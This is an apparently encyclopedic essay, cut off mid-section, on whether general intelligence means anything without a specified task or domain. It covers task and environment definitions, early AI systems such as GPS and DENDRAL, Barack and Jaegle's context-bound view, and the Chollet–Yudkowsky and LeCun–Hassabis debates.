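# Whether General-Purpose Intelligence Means Anything Without a Specified Task or Domain

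## The question and its terms

General intelligence is the supposed ability of a person, an animal or a machine to cope with many kinds of problem rather than one. Psychologists have long applied the idea to people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up as a goal under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several companies are now developing general-purpose robots, meant to do many jobs in many places without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each. Researchers disagree about whether the idea makes sense unless the problems are specified. Some hold that intelligence is always intelligence at something, so an all-purpose mind with no stated task is an incoherent goal. Others hold that generality, the range of tasks an agent can do or learn to do with given resources, is a real property that comes in degrees.

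The disagreement matters in practice when a buyer has to test a robot advertised as able to do anything. In October 2024 Elon Musk presented Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. "It can basically do anything you want," he told the audience, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Unveils Tesla Optimus Robot That Can ‘Be Your Friend’*, and he gave babysitting, dog-walking, lawn-mowing and fetching groceries as examples. A buyer could test the robot on those tasks, but no list of tasks covers "anything", and if the robot mows the lawn well but walks the dog badly, whether it passes depends on how much the buyer cares about each. Testing is easier when the maker names the chores, as with the robot in ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), whose listed chores include loading washers, folding towels and chopping vegetables. Tesla has grown more specific too. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes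 Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the first outside customers will get the robot for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or need to run around the clock.

### Environments, tasks and ranges of tasks

An *environment* is whatever an agent acts on and receives observations from, including the rules by which it changes. A chess player's environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. A kitchen robot's environment is the crockery, the cupboards, the washing-up water that cools as the robot works, and the people who walk in. An environment alone does not define success or failure. A *task* is an environment together with a criterion of success in it, so two people playing each other at chess have different tasks if one is trying to win and the other is trying to lose, as a parent might against a child.

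*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, describes a driving problem that shows how much depends on the criterion for success. A vehicle of mass 2 starts at rest at position 2 on a frictionless surface, with 10 units of energy that the driver can use at any rate from 0 to 10 units a second. The goal is to get past position 10 in under 5 seconds with some energy left. At full power, the vehicle arrives after 2.863 seconds but runs out of energy after 1 second. At 0.15 units a second, it arrives after 9.865 seconds with 8.52 units left. The paper presents these as a fast solution and an energy-efficient one, but both fail the stated goal, the first because it uses all its energy and the second because it takes too long. A steady 2 units a second would meet the goal, taking about 4.2 seconds and leaving about 1.7 units. The vehicle and surface are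 the same in all three runs, and without the goal there is no way to rank them.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on its past observations and actions. "Full power until the energy is gone" is one example. A chess player's policy determines the next move from the game so far. A dishwashing robot's policy must cover, among other things, what to do when a plate is still greasy after washing.

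A *domain* is a family of tasks that share structure, such as chess positions or household chores. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, points out that every home has different objects in different places. But in nearly all homes, the right place to grip a spoon is the handle, and dirty clothes belong in the hamper. These regularities let practice in one home help in the next.

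Scoring an agent on a set of tasks requires a *task distribution*, which is the set together with a probability or weight for each task. The score is the weighted average of the agent's results. A robot that folds towels correctly nine times in ten and makes beds correctly three times in ten would score 84% for an owner with nine towel jobs for every bed, but 36% for an owner with nine beds for every towel job. Predictions about general-purpose robots often leave out the weights. In Reuters' *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), the head of a robot-software company expects humanoids to complete most general-purpose tasks from verbal instructions as soon as 2027, but to take much longer to become useful around the house. "Most" has no definite value without a list of tasks and their weights, and housework can hardly have much weight in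 whatever list is behind that forecast.

The last basic term is *inductive bias*, the set of assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations from its data over others. If a robot is shown ten mugs being put in the left-hand cupboard, the examples fit "mugs go on the left", "anything with a handle goes on the left" and "use the left cupboard until it is full" equally well. The robot's inductive bias must therefore settle which rule it adopts, and a preference that suits one kitchen may work badly in another. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) treat it as the core mathematical point about machine learning that gains in performance require assumptions about the class of problems.

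### Three readings of "without a specified task"

On the strictest reading, "intelligence without a specified task" means intelligence with no criterion of success at all. This *no-criterion reading* is rare. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions by psychologists, AI researchers and dictionaries, and success at some goal is one of the features that recur. An exception is *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes measuring a system's capacity to generate outputs, regardless of whether they are correct. By that measure, a system with unlimited capacity and wrong outputs is a powerful generaliser with poor calibration, not an unintelligent system. Its outputs can be judged correct or incorrect only once someone specifies a domain. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 is false at a shop till but true in the arithmetic whose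 only numbers are 0 and 1. The computer scientist H. Nakashima, whose definition Legg and Hutter include, comes close to the no-criterion reading. He defines intelligence as the ability to process information properly, and adds that the criteria for "properly" are not available beforehand. His definition still involves criteria, however, because the system acquires them as it works.

More often people mean that nobody has named a single task in advance, though everyone assumes a range. On this *open-range reading*, the term works like a housekeeper's job, where the family doesn't list every chore but everyone knows roughly what housework includes. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes a similar test by the robot maker Figure, which tried its Helix 2.5 control model in 30 homes around the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no training data. The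 robot had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, and Figure gave credit only for a complete job. It succeeded 56% of the time, against 8% for an otherwise identical system that lacked the new pretraining, which is broad initial training on recordings of human activity. The furniture and layouts were unfamiliar, but Figure had set the range beforehand, and it was still quite narrow, covering three chores in the homes of one region.

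The *every-task reading* covers every possible task, including those in a kitchen where success means dirtier plates. Musk's "anything", taken literally, belongs here, as do some careful definitions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes acquiring and using competencies "across any domain of tasks", given enough time and information, and Legg and Hutter's formal measure covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues sort published definitions of AGI by scope into four groups: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything humans can do that is important. Only "anything" gives the every-task reading. The other three are open ranges, whose boundaries somebody has to draw.

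The buyer could tell the readings apart by asking which complaints the seller would accept. If the seller meant an open range of tasks, the buyer could fairly complain about an unmade bed but not an unfilled tooth. If the seller meant every task, the buyer could fairly complain about any failure. If the seller had no criterion in mind, the buyer would have no basis for complaint or praise.

Much of the dispute over general intelligence comes from switching between these readings. A critic may observe that no behaviour is better than any other without a criterion, and conclude that a robot with no stated job is a confused idea, even though its builders had a range of tasks in mind. Or the critic may show that no agent can excel at every possible task, and treat this as refuting people who claimed only a wide range. Enthusiasts switch in the other direction, inferring from good results in thirty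 homes that a machine can do whatever anyone can think of. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused the computer scientist Yann LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reject the charge.

### When the specification arrives

A *task specification* is anything that shows an agent or its builders what counts as success, such as a reward, an instruction or a demonstration. People can provide it when they design, train or use a system.

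People can specify a machine's task when they design it, train it or use it. Airliners and dishwashers get their tasks at the design stage. In an example from Thórisson and colleagues, an airliner must move 300 passengers across the Atlantic within 8 hours, and engineers turn those figures into requirements before they build anything. A robot arm may leave the factory fit for many jobs and get its task in training, when its owner demonstrates only towel-folding to it. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers requests in words, gets its task later still, from its user. Its developers finish training it without knowing whether the next user wants a sonnet or a letter to the tax office. Robots that take instructions also get their tasks in use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of a robot in a new kitchen, which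 needs to know what its owners would like it to cook and which behaviours they would like it to avoid. The owners need not put this into words. *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, lists alternatives that include pictures of the finished state, videos of a person doing the job, rewards and rough sketches of a movement.

When a system's task is left open until use, the user has to specify it, and users give brief instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 manipulation tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. People wrote an average of 9.1 words for one-step tasks and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps, and the share of steps they spelled out separately fell from 100% to 21%. Xu and Wu then used instructions of varying explicitness to test vision-language-action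 models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, on 120 simulated tasks. The best model, π0.5, succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction stated every action, object and destination, and 22.8% of the time when it stated only an intent, such as "I want the objects sorted by color."

The roboticist Pulkit Agrawal argued in *The Task Specification Problem* (2022) that the primary obstacle to a robot butler is how humans transfer their knowledge to robots, and that learning algorithms and hardware matter less. The drop from 38.0% to 22.8% partly supports this claim. But π0.5 also failed on more than 60% of attempts when the whole task was spelled out, and Lambert reports that Tesla still counts the robot's hands and durability among its unsolved problems.

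The moments also depend on one another. A user's instruction can only select from the jobs that the robot's body and training make possible, a range that its designers and trainers largely settled long before. Xu and Wu found that the success rate of another model, π0-FAST, on jobs of several steps rose from 8.2% to 19.5% when they issued the same explicit commands one at a time instead of all together. They attributed this to training data full of short commands for single actions.

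### Doing and learning

Being able to do many tasks is different from being able to learn many tasks. A chess program may beat every human player but have no means of learning draughts, while a child who plays neither game can learn both. Definitions of intelligence differ over which ability matters. In Legg and Hutter's collection, H. Masum speaks of "doing well at a broad range of tasks", while the psychologist H. Woodrow calls intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity" and the AI developer P. Voss asks for "the ability to learn anything". Robot companies make both kinds of claim. Musk said of Optimus that whatever people can think of, "it will do". 1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, announced in January 2026 that its new model opens the door for robots to "teach themselves anything". This is a promise about learning, so it is compatible with a robot that can do rather little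 when first delivered.

The buyer needs a different test for each promise. They can test what a robot can do by giving it a sample of chores and counting the successes. They can test what it can learn by choosing a chore it has never done and measuring how much practice it needs to reach a given standard. Figure's results include some evidence of both kinds. The 56% is a score for doing familiar kinds of chore in unfamiliar homes, and doesn't measure how readily the robot would learn to iron. As evidence about learning, Fox reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific training data as its predecessor needed for a comparable behaviour.

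Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning, partly because speed of adaptation gives a clear number, whereas testing everything a system can do requires an ever-growing list of tasks. But someone still has to choose the new tasks for a test of learning and set a limit on time and data. The limit matters because a robot that needed forty years of practice to learn to iron would meet a definition that allows sufficient time, yet be useless in practice.

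*Extended Intelligence* (2022) and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argue that intelligence, or general intelligence, can be defined only relative to a set or distribution of tasks. LeCun and his co-authors argue that humans, the usual model of generality, are themselves specialists. Legg, Hutter and Hassabis treat general intelligence as real, and Legg and Hutter have proposed a way to measure it.

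## The view that intelligence is always for a task in a setting

The General Problem Solver (GPS), the first widely known attempt at an all-purpose problem-solver, needed separate information for each kind of problem. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed it from 1957 to explore both the general mechanisms of problem-solving and how people solve problems. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) explained that the name reflected the hope that the program would handle a wide range of tasks, and that its organisation was in many respects independent of the task.

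### General methods and expert knowledge

GPS compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference between them and searched for an operation that would reduce it. In one run, the task was to turn the logical formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The parts of the two formulas are in a different order, and the first has an "if" where the second has an "or". GPS had a table linking differences like these to the rules of logic that could remove them.

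The table came from what Newell called a task environment, not from the program's general core. A task environment was in effect a domain written out for the machine, with its own facts, operations and tests. This version of GPS had one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which is about ferrying people safely across a river. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic task environment 2,100 and the puzzle task environment 900. GPS could use only one task environment at a time, and anyone who wanted it to play chess had to write another, because its general method relied on people to supply the knowledge and goals for each domain.

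Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford University came to think that knowledge mattered more than method. Their program DENDRAL worked out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into under an electron beam. One part of the program generated chemically plausible structures. Another predicted the spectrum each would produce, so that the program could rank the structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the real one. These general parts could handle any molecule in a very large class, but they were slow. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1970) estimated that methods specialised for one family of compounds, the amines, were up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones. They distinguished a program's generality, the range of problems it can attempt, from its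 expertness, how good its answers are and what resources they take. DENDRAL was an expert on some families of molecules and a novice or worse on most of chemistry.

A medical program provides a cleaner comparison because its builders changed the knowledge and kept the reasoning method. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described how his group replaced the infectious disease rules in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, with 55 rules about lung disease. The engineers got the new rules from a lung specialist in less than 50 hours of joint work. On 150 new cases, the resulting program, PUFF, agreed with the specialist between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. Feigenbaum concluded that problem-solving power comes primarily from specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from the generality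 of the reasoning method. PUFF's results support that conclusion, though they also show that one reasoning method could work in two branches of medicine.

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, turned the lesson into a Knowledge Principle. They argued that a system performs at a high level primarily because of what it knows about its domain, and that only a small portion of that knowledge applies across domains without losing most of its power. They illustrated this with DENDRAL's work on a molecule with the formula C20H43N. The constraints of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 possible structures. Three further bodies of chemical knowledge cut the number to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then cut it to one. Some of that last reduction must be due to the data, since the rules can't be applied without a separate resonance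 measurement.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also saw a need for breadth. Expert systems, which worked from specialists' rules, did well until a problem fell outside those rules, and then failed absurdly. A skin-disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with other fields, and Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligent programs would often have to do the same. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recalled in *DENDRAL* that the project had also sought generality, by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge. The expert-system builders' theory of where competence comes from is therefore compatible with general intelligence, because it allows one system to acquire specialised knowledge of many domains, as large language models do.

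### Bodies and surroundings

GPS and DENDRAL worked on problems that people had already put into symbols. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted machines that dealt with the world directly. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots that operated unsupervised in ordinary offices, without a central system for modelling the world and planning. Several layers of behaviour ran at once, each connecting the sensors to the wheels. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot's path through an office depended on the desks and doorways as well as the program, and no part of the program contained the path. On this account, ability comes from the interaction between a body and its surroundings. Brooks returned to this theme in a 2025 essay on humanoid robots.

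The robots are also evidence for a modest kind of generality. Jordanous (2020), looking back at the 1991 paper, notes that Brooks wanted to do away with engineered environments as well as explicit representations. His robots had to work in rooms that nobody had arranged for them. Their ability depended on roughly the right sort of surroundings, but not on a particular layout.

Other writers go further and say that the word "intelligence" has no fixed meaning until someone names an application. Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, points out that people test birds on human skills but never test humans on bird skills, such as the boreal chickadee's ability to store as many as 80,000 seeds in different places and remember where they are. He also notes that a shopping site's recommender succeeds if a customer likes one suggestion in ten, whereas a self-driving car with that success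 rate would be a disaster. Loukides would therefore drop the idea of general intelligence and define intelligence separately for each project. Yet he also calls it an important achievement for one model to work in over 600 different contexts. People who believe in degrees of generality could accept that description and ask only for a name for the model's breadth.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that a "universal goal" covering every application is absurd, because any actions that served some of the goals within it would harm others. For example, an agent that pursued both clean plates and dirty plates would have no reason to turn on the tap. An agent can act intelligently only if it has a definite goal, which makes some states of the world better than others from its perspective.

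Weinbaum and Veitas object to definitions of intelligence that start from a given goal or domain, because these leave out how an agent comes to have goals and recognise problems in the first place. A baby, for instance, starts learning to talk before anything it says is clear. They do not conclude that intelligence is always relative to a given task, but treat it as the process by which agents, goals and distinctions take shape. They admit that nobody can describe this process clearly. Their objection about where criteria come from is fair, but their account offers no way to tell whether one such process is more intelligent than another.

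### Which system is intelligent?

In *Extended Intelligence*, David Barack of the University of Pennsylvania and Andrew Jaegle of DeepMind argue from this dependence on tasks and surroundings to a claim about what sort of thing can be intelligent. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it, as an unbroken glass is fragile. Likewise, a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen. Barack and Jaegle don't define intelligence as a mechanism, because creatures with very different brains may be equally good at a task. The disposition comes in degrees, so a cook who makes misshapen pancakes still has some of it. But there is a minimum, and a rock has no disposition to play tennis, even badly.

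They then ask which system has a given disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket can be connected so that a bulb lights when someone screws it in. None of the three parts lights bulbs alone, and neither does any pair of them. Each part has its own dispositions, such as the wire's disposition to conduct current, but only the whole system has the disposition to light bulbs.

To apply this reasoning to agents, Barack and Jaegle need a test for whether someone has picked out the right system. They build it from a puzzle about dispositions by the philosopher C. B. Martin. In the puzzle, a device that philosophers call a *fink* makes a wire go dead whenever someone connects the wire to a battery. The wire seems to have the disposition to conduct, yet it would never conduct when connected. Martin used such cases to argue that a thing can have a disposition even if it would not respond when triggered.

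Barack and Jaegle answer that claims about what a wire would do concern the wire as it actually is, and actual wires have no such device. Adding one changes the system. An *autofink* would be a system that has a disposition but blocks its own response. They argue that this is impossible, because a system whose make-up prevents the response never had the disposition. Under their *autofink test*, if a system would fail to respond to the trigger even without outside interference, then either it lacks the proposed disposition or the proposer has drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place.

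They apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has to get from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He has no aids and turns at random, but the regular street grid limits where he can go, and he eventually arrives. Notto makes the same trip with a notebook of directions and does much better. Wotto is hiking in the woods, has lost his phone and wants to get back to his car. He also wanders at random, but the woods have no grid and no cues he can use, so he never finds the car.

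Otto and Wotto have the same impairment and lack the same equipment, so the difference between them must come from the street grid. The difference between Otto and Notto comes from the notebook. Barack and Jaegle infer from these cases that agents in general can't perform tasks unless certain parts of their context are present, so an agent considered alone fails the autofink test. They conclude that the disposition, and hence the intelligence, belongs to an agent in a context.

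### Does the setting belong to the ability?

The result of the test depends on what counts as the trigger and what counts as the system. Barack and Jaegle first say that Otto passes, because he would find his way if someone put him in Manhattan. Here Manhattan is part of the trigger, and the disposition is Otto's. They later say that Otto without Manhattan fails, so the disposition belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan, which makes the city part of the system. The same choice arises with the light bulb, where the socket counts as part of the system and the bulb as part of the trigger, although light requires both. Since the test doesn't settle whether the setting belongs to the trigger or the system, a defender of general intelligence can always put it in the trigger. A generally intelligent agent would then be one that would succeed if placed in any of a wide range of settings, and the intelligence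 would belong to the agent.

Barack and Jaegle recognise a closely related difficulty, which they call the problem of external grounds. A plant has the disposition to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do it, but carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. By the same reasoning, Otto may need a street grid without the grid being part of what is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle call this problem profound and accept that the autofink test cannot solve it. Repeating the test identifies the smallest system that can perform the task, but that system includes everything the task requires, including the air Otto breathes.

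They therefore add a *specificity condition*: a part of the context belongs to the intelligent system only if the task requires it and it is not present across different types of task. This rules out oxygen, which Otto needs for tennis and mathematics as much as for navigation. The condition would also rule out Otto, who is present in all his tasks, but Barack and Jaegle reply that they were asking which parts of the context to add to an agent, so the agent is already included.

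The condition has odd results. If Notto uses his notebook only to find his way, it counts as part of the intelligent system. If he also depends on it for cooking, paying bills and remembering names, the condition excludes it because, like oxygen, it is present across types of task. So the more widely he relies on the notebook, the weaker the case for counting it as part of his intelligence. The condition also seems to make a chess opponent part of the player's ability to win, since the player needs an opponent to win at chess but not to wash up. Barack and Jaegle do not claim that their two conditions are necessary or sufficient, only that they handle a range of central cases.

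Their argument better supports the claim that performance depends on the setting than the claim that the setting is part of what is intelligent. The first claim matters more to the dispute over general intelligence. A man in Otto's condition gets to the museum in Manhattan but stays lost in the woods, whether the street grid is part of his ability or merely something he needs. We therefore can't describe how well he navigates without specifying where.

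### Context-bound, task-particular and incommensurable

Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence is context-bound, so "this agent is intelligent" is always short for "this agent is intelligent in this context". They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Old Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated tool factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with much less effort, and he would do better on a modern aptitude test. But George would do badly on a test of the skills that Fred's world demanded. Imagining Fred growing up in George's world wouldn't settle which man is more intelligent, because Fred's success came partly from traits such as a willingness to submit to authority through a long apprenticeship, which might be useless there. An examiner could still compare how quickly the two men learned in a range of settings, but would have to choose the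 settings.

They also hold that intelligence is specific to particular tasks. A mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one, so changing the context can change the task. They add that researchers have no agreed way to tell tasks apart. Theorists may describe the same task differently, and a single mathematical description may fit several tasks. This makes it hard to measure generality by counting tasks, since a robot that can fold bath towels, hand towels and tea towels could be credited with one task or three.

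Finally, Barack and Jaegle call intelligence incommensurable, meaning that no measure of it is independent of agent and context. In their example, agent A scores 1.0 on one task and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. If the tasks have equal weight, A and B tie. If the first task has 60% of the weight, A leads by 0.6 to 0.5, and if it has 40%, B leads by 0.5 to 0.4. But an agent that scored 0.6 on both tasks would beat B under any weights. Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons on a stated task in a stated context, and even across many tasks once someone supplies the weights. They reject a single ranking of all agents over all contexts and tasks, so "incommensurable" overstates their position.

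They therefore conclude that a truly general artificial intelligence is incoherent unless someone qualifies what "general" means, though they do not think that work on agents with many abilities is fruitless. In their view, a set of benchmark tasks amounts to one specific task, which is to maximise performance on that set. Their conclusion counts against the every-task reading of general intelligence but not the open-range reading, because a claim about household chores in unfamiliar homes already includes the qualification they ask for.

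Barack and Jaegle are less convincing on a machine that outperforms the smartest human at every task people now do. They reply that building it would take new technology and culture, which would also give people new abilities, so comparing the machine with people today is unfair. That may be true if the question is whether the machine would outperform people of its own time. But it would still outperform today's smartest human at every current task, so an engineer who had promised to build such a machine would have done so.

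### Whether the word becomes too specific to use

If intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, any change of context seems to produce a different bearer of intelligence. Otto with his notebook in the morning would be a different system from Otto with his notebook in the evening, so nobody could say that he navigates equally well at both times. The word "intelligent" would then apply only to one agent at one moment, and it would be useless for predicting anything.

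Barack and Jaegle answer with an analogy from curve-fitting. In the equation y = mx + b, the parameters m and b determine the line, and the variables x and y give the points along it. They suggest that contexts also have parameters and variables. If the time of day is a variable, then Otto-in-Manhattan is the same system in the morning and the evening, and one judgement of his intelligence applies to both. They decline to specify which features of a context are variables and which are parameters, and they say their view is compatible even with treating every feature as a parameter.

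This shows that the view doesn't force the word to be uselessly specific, though it leaves open how specific the word should be. The view also allows most of what believers in generality want. If the time of day can vary without affecting Otto's success, his ability is general over times of day. If he could also find his way in Boston, Cairo and the woods, it would be general over places. Figure's household trial varied the homes but not the chores, so its result describes an ability that is somewhat general over homes but not over chores. An agent's generality could then be the range of features that can change without making it fail. This property comes in degrees, and Barack and Jaegle have given no reason to think it isn't real.

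### Adding up every setting

If ability depends on the setting, one way to get an overall measure is to test the agent in each setting and add up the results. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers a proposal of this kind by Gamez, who calls the settings *umwelts* and says that a single figure for intelligence requires a sum over all of them. Chen objects that nobody can carry out the sum, because there is no complete list of environments and tasks, and nobody can measure an agent's ability in environments they have never seen. Any real test covers only a selection, and the selection biases the result. For example, a history teacher might look brilliant or ordinary depending on how many questions were about physics.

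The objection is decisive if every setting counts equally, because equal weights on an endless list cannot add up to a finite total. Suppose instead that the first setting has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, an examiner who has tested an agent in the first ten settings knows its total score to within 1/1,024, however long the list is.

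The score then depends on the order of the list. An agent that succeeds only in the first environment scores 1/2, but if that environment moves to tenth place, the same agent scores 1/1,024. Barack and Jaegle make a similar point about theoretical measures, that an infinite set of tasks with a particular weighting still defines one specific task. *The Relativity of AGI* offers a proof that generality depends on the distribution of tasks. So Chen is right that an unweighted sum is impossible, and a weighted sum, though possible, reflects somebody's view of which settings matter.

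Chen also thinks that definitions based on success across environments include too much. Some viruses can infect several species, and microscopic animals called tardigrades survive freezing temperatures and high pressures, but few people would call either intelligent. The same objection applies to Barack and Jaegle, who require only a minimal agent with a policy and the apparatus that carries it out. A very simple creature could meet that requirement.

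Chen still compares people with machines on specific skills. If a person and an AI system both learn to recognise faces in Japan, an examiner can test both on faces in the United States, the Netherlands and Kenya to see how far each one's skill extends. Chen also proposes a universal definition of intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. But what counts as a benefit depends on the agent's goals, and an agent may predict the weather well and people's behaviour badly. To say how well it predicts overall, someone has to decide how much each kind of prediction counts.

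## The view that human intelligence is itself specialised

Humans are the usual example of general intelligence. Most definitions of AGI measure machines against them, and they are often cited as evidence that an all-purpose mind can exist. François Chollet, Yann LeCun and others reject this example. They argue that human intelligence is specialised in the problems humans face, and that it looks general to us because those are the problems we notice.

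### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's coins

Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He called intelligence situational because a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He was arguing against the prediction that a machine slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. Chollet thought this prediction treated intelligence as something a brain could have in any amount, whatever its surroundings.

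Chollet asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. The brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and he doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He added that children who grow up in the wild never acquire human language or behaviour. He also appealed to a no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

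Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, replied the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that problem-solving depends on the environment, and said he knew of no major technical writer who denied it. But he argued that people can function on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because there, as on Earth, past experience is a guide to what will happen next. If the charge of an electron changed without pattern between measurements, people would be helpless. On his account, human intelligence therefore needs a certain kind of environment, but that kind is very broad.

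Yudkowsky used methods of predicting coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another without being universal. The narrowest method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, a formula from probability theory, initially favours no particular bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If 73 of the first 100 flips are heads, the result is 74/102, or about 72.5%, close to the narrow method's 73%. If only 7 are heads, Laplace's rule gives about 8%, while the narrow method still gives 73%.

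Laplace's rule ignores the order of the flips. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads approaches one in three, whereas a person soon predicts every flip. Yudkowsky ranked Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method, above the person. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and favours the shorter ones, so it can learn any pattern that a short program generates. No real computer could run it. Each of the three handles a wider range of patterns than the one before, but none can predict a fair coin.

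This ordering assumes that sequences with patterns matter more than sequences without them. Yudkowsky defended the assumption by noting that, in our world, a million heads in a row are more likely to be followed by another head. Chollet could accept that and still say that intelligence is relative to a kind of universe. But specialising in a universe with regularities limits intelligence much less than specialising in being human.

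Yudkowsky thought it an open question how well the brain's control of movement could adapt to an octopus's body. It might resemble a method that always predicts 73% heads, or Laplace's rule starting with 72 heads and 26 tails, which also predicts 73% at first but can learn. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the second method's estimate would fall to 13%. Either way, he expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. On children raised in the wild, he pointed out that the human visual cortex, which handles sight, doesn't develop well without visual input either. Evolution relies on whatever is always present, so a child's need for human company doesn't show how much of an adult's intelligence is stored in society.

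People can drive cars and fly aeroplanes, so they aren't confined to the problems their ancestors faced. This is weaker evidence about the brain alone, because engineers designed the controls for human hands and eyes. Astronauts on the Moon likewise needed spacesuits and a large organisation behind them. Chollet would credit much of this to civilisation. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees also belong to a wider system, yet humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees. Even if civilisation deserves much of the credit, a human brain can make use of a far wider range of surroundings than a chimpanzee's can.

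Real animals are harder to rank than coin predictors. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in an essay summarised by The New Atlantis, also denies that humans have general-purpose minds, and argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. The New Atlantis adds that dogs read human gestures in ways chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools far better than dogs do. A human can't do everything an octopus can, so calling the human more general means comparing the breadth of two partly different sets of abilities.

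### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, held a similar view well before it caused a public quarrel. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". His group at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". That December, in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS".

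LeCun's main argument on the podcast was that people seem general to themselves because the problems they can grasp are the ones they can think of. "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine," as Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him, but there are many problems we can't imagine. He also said that other animals and computers beat us at some tasks. He said we "suck" at chess, because a brain can't search a tree of possible moves quickly enough or hold it in memory. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking ahead three moves by each player means considering 30 to the sixth power, or 729 million, lines of play.

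The examples don't support the argument about blind spots. People can easily imagine perfect chess, and they know they fall short of it. A real blind spot would be a problem nobody thinks to pose, such as learning a long list of answers that follow no pattern. Most mathematically possible problems may be like that, but Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies here too: failing at patternless problems matters little in a world full of patterns.

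Hassabis answered on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his posts. He called brains "extremely general" but accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. He held that generality depends on what a system's architecture could learn in theory. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation if suitably programmed. According to Hassabis, human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

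Hassabis also used the chess example to argue the opposite. He acknowledged that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfectly, since his memory and his time for each move are limited. But he found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

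### What a Turing machine can and cannot show

The comparison with Turing machines is sound in one respect. A patient person with enough pencils and paper could follow the instructions of any chess program and play the same moves. But a computer may take a billion simple steps in a second, and a person taking one step a second would need nearly 32 years to do the same, which is too slow for a real game.

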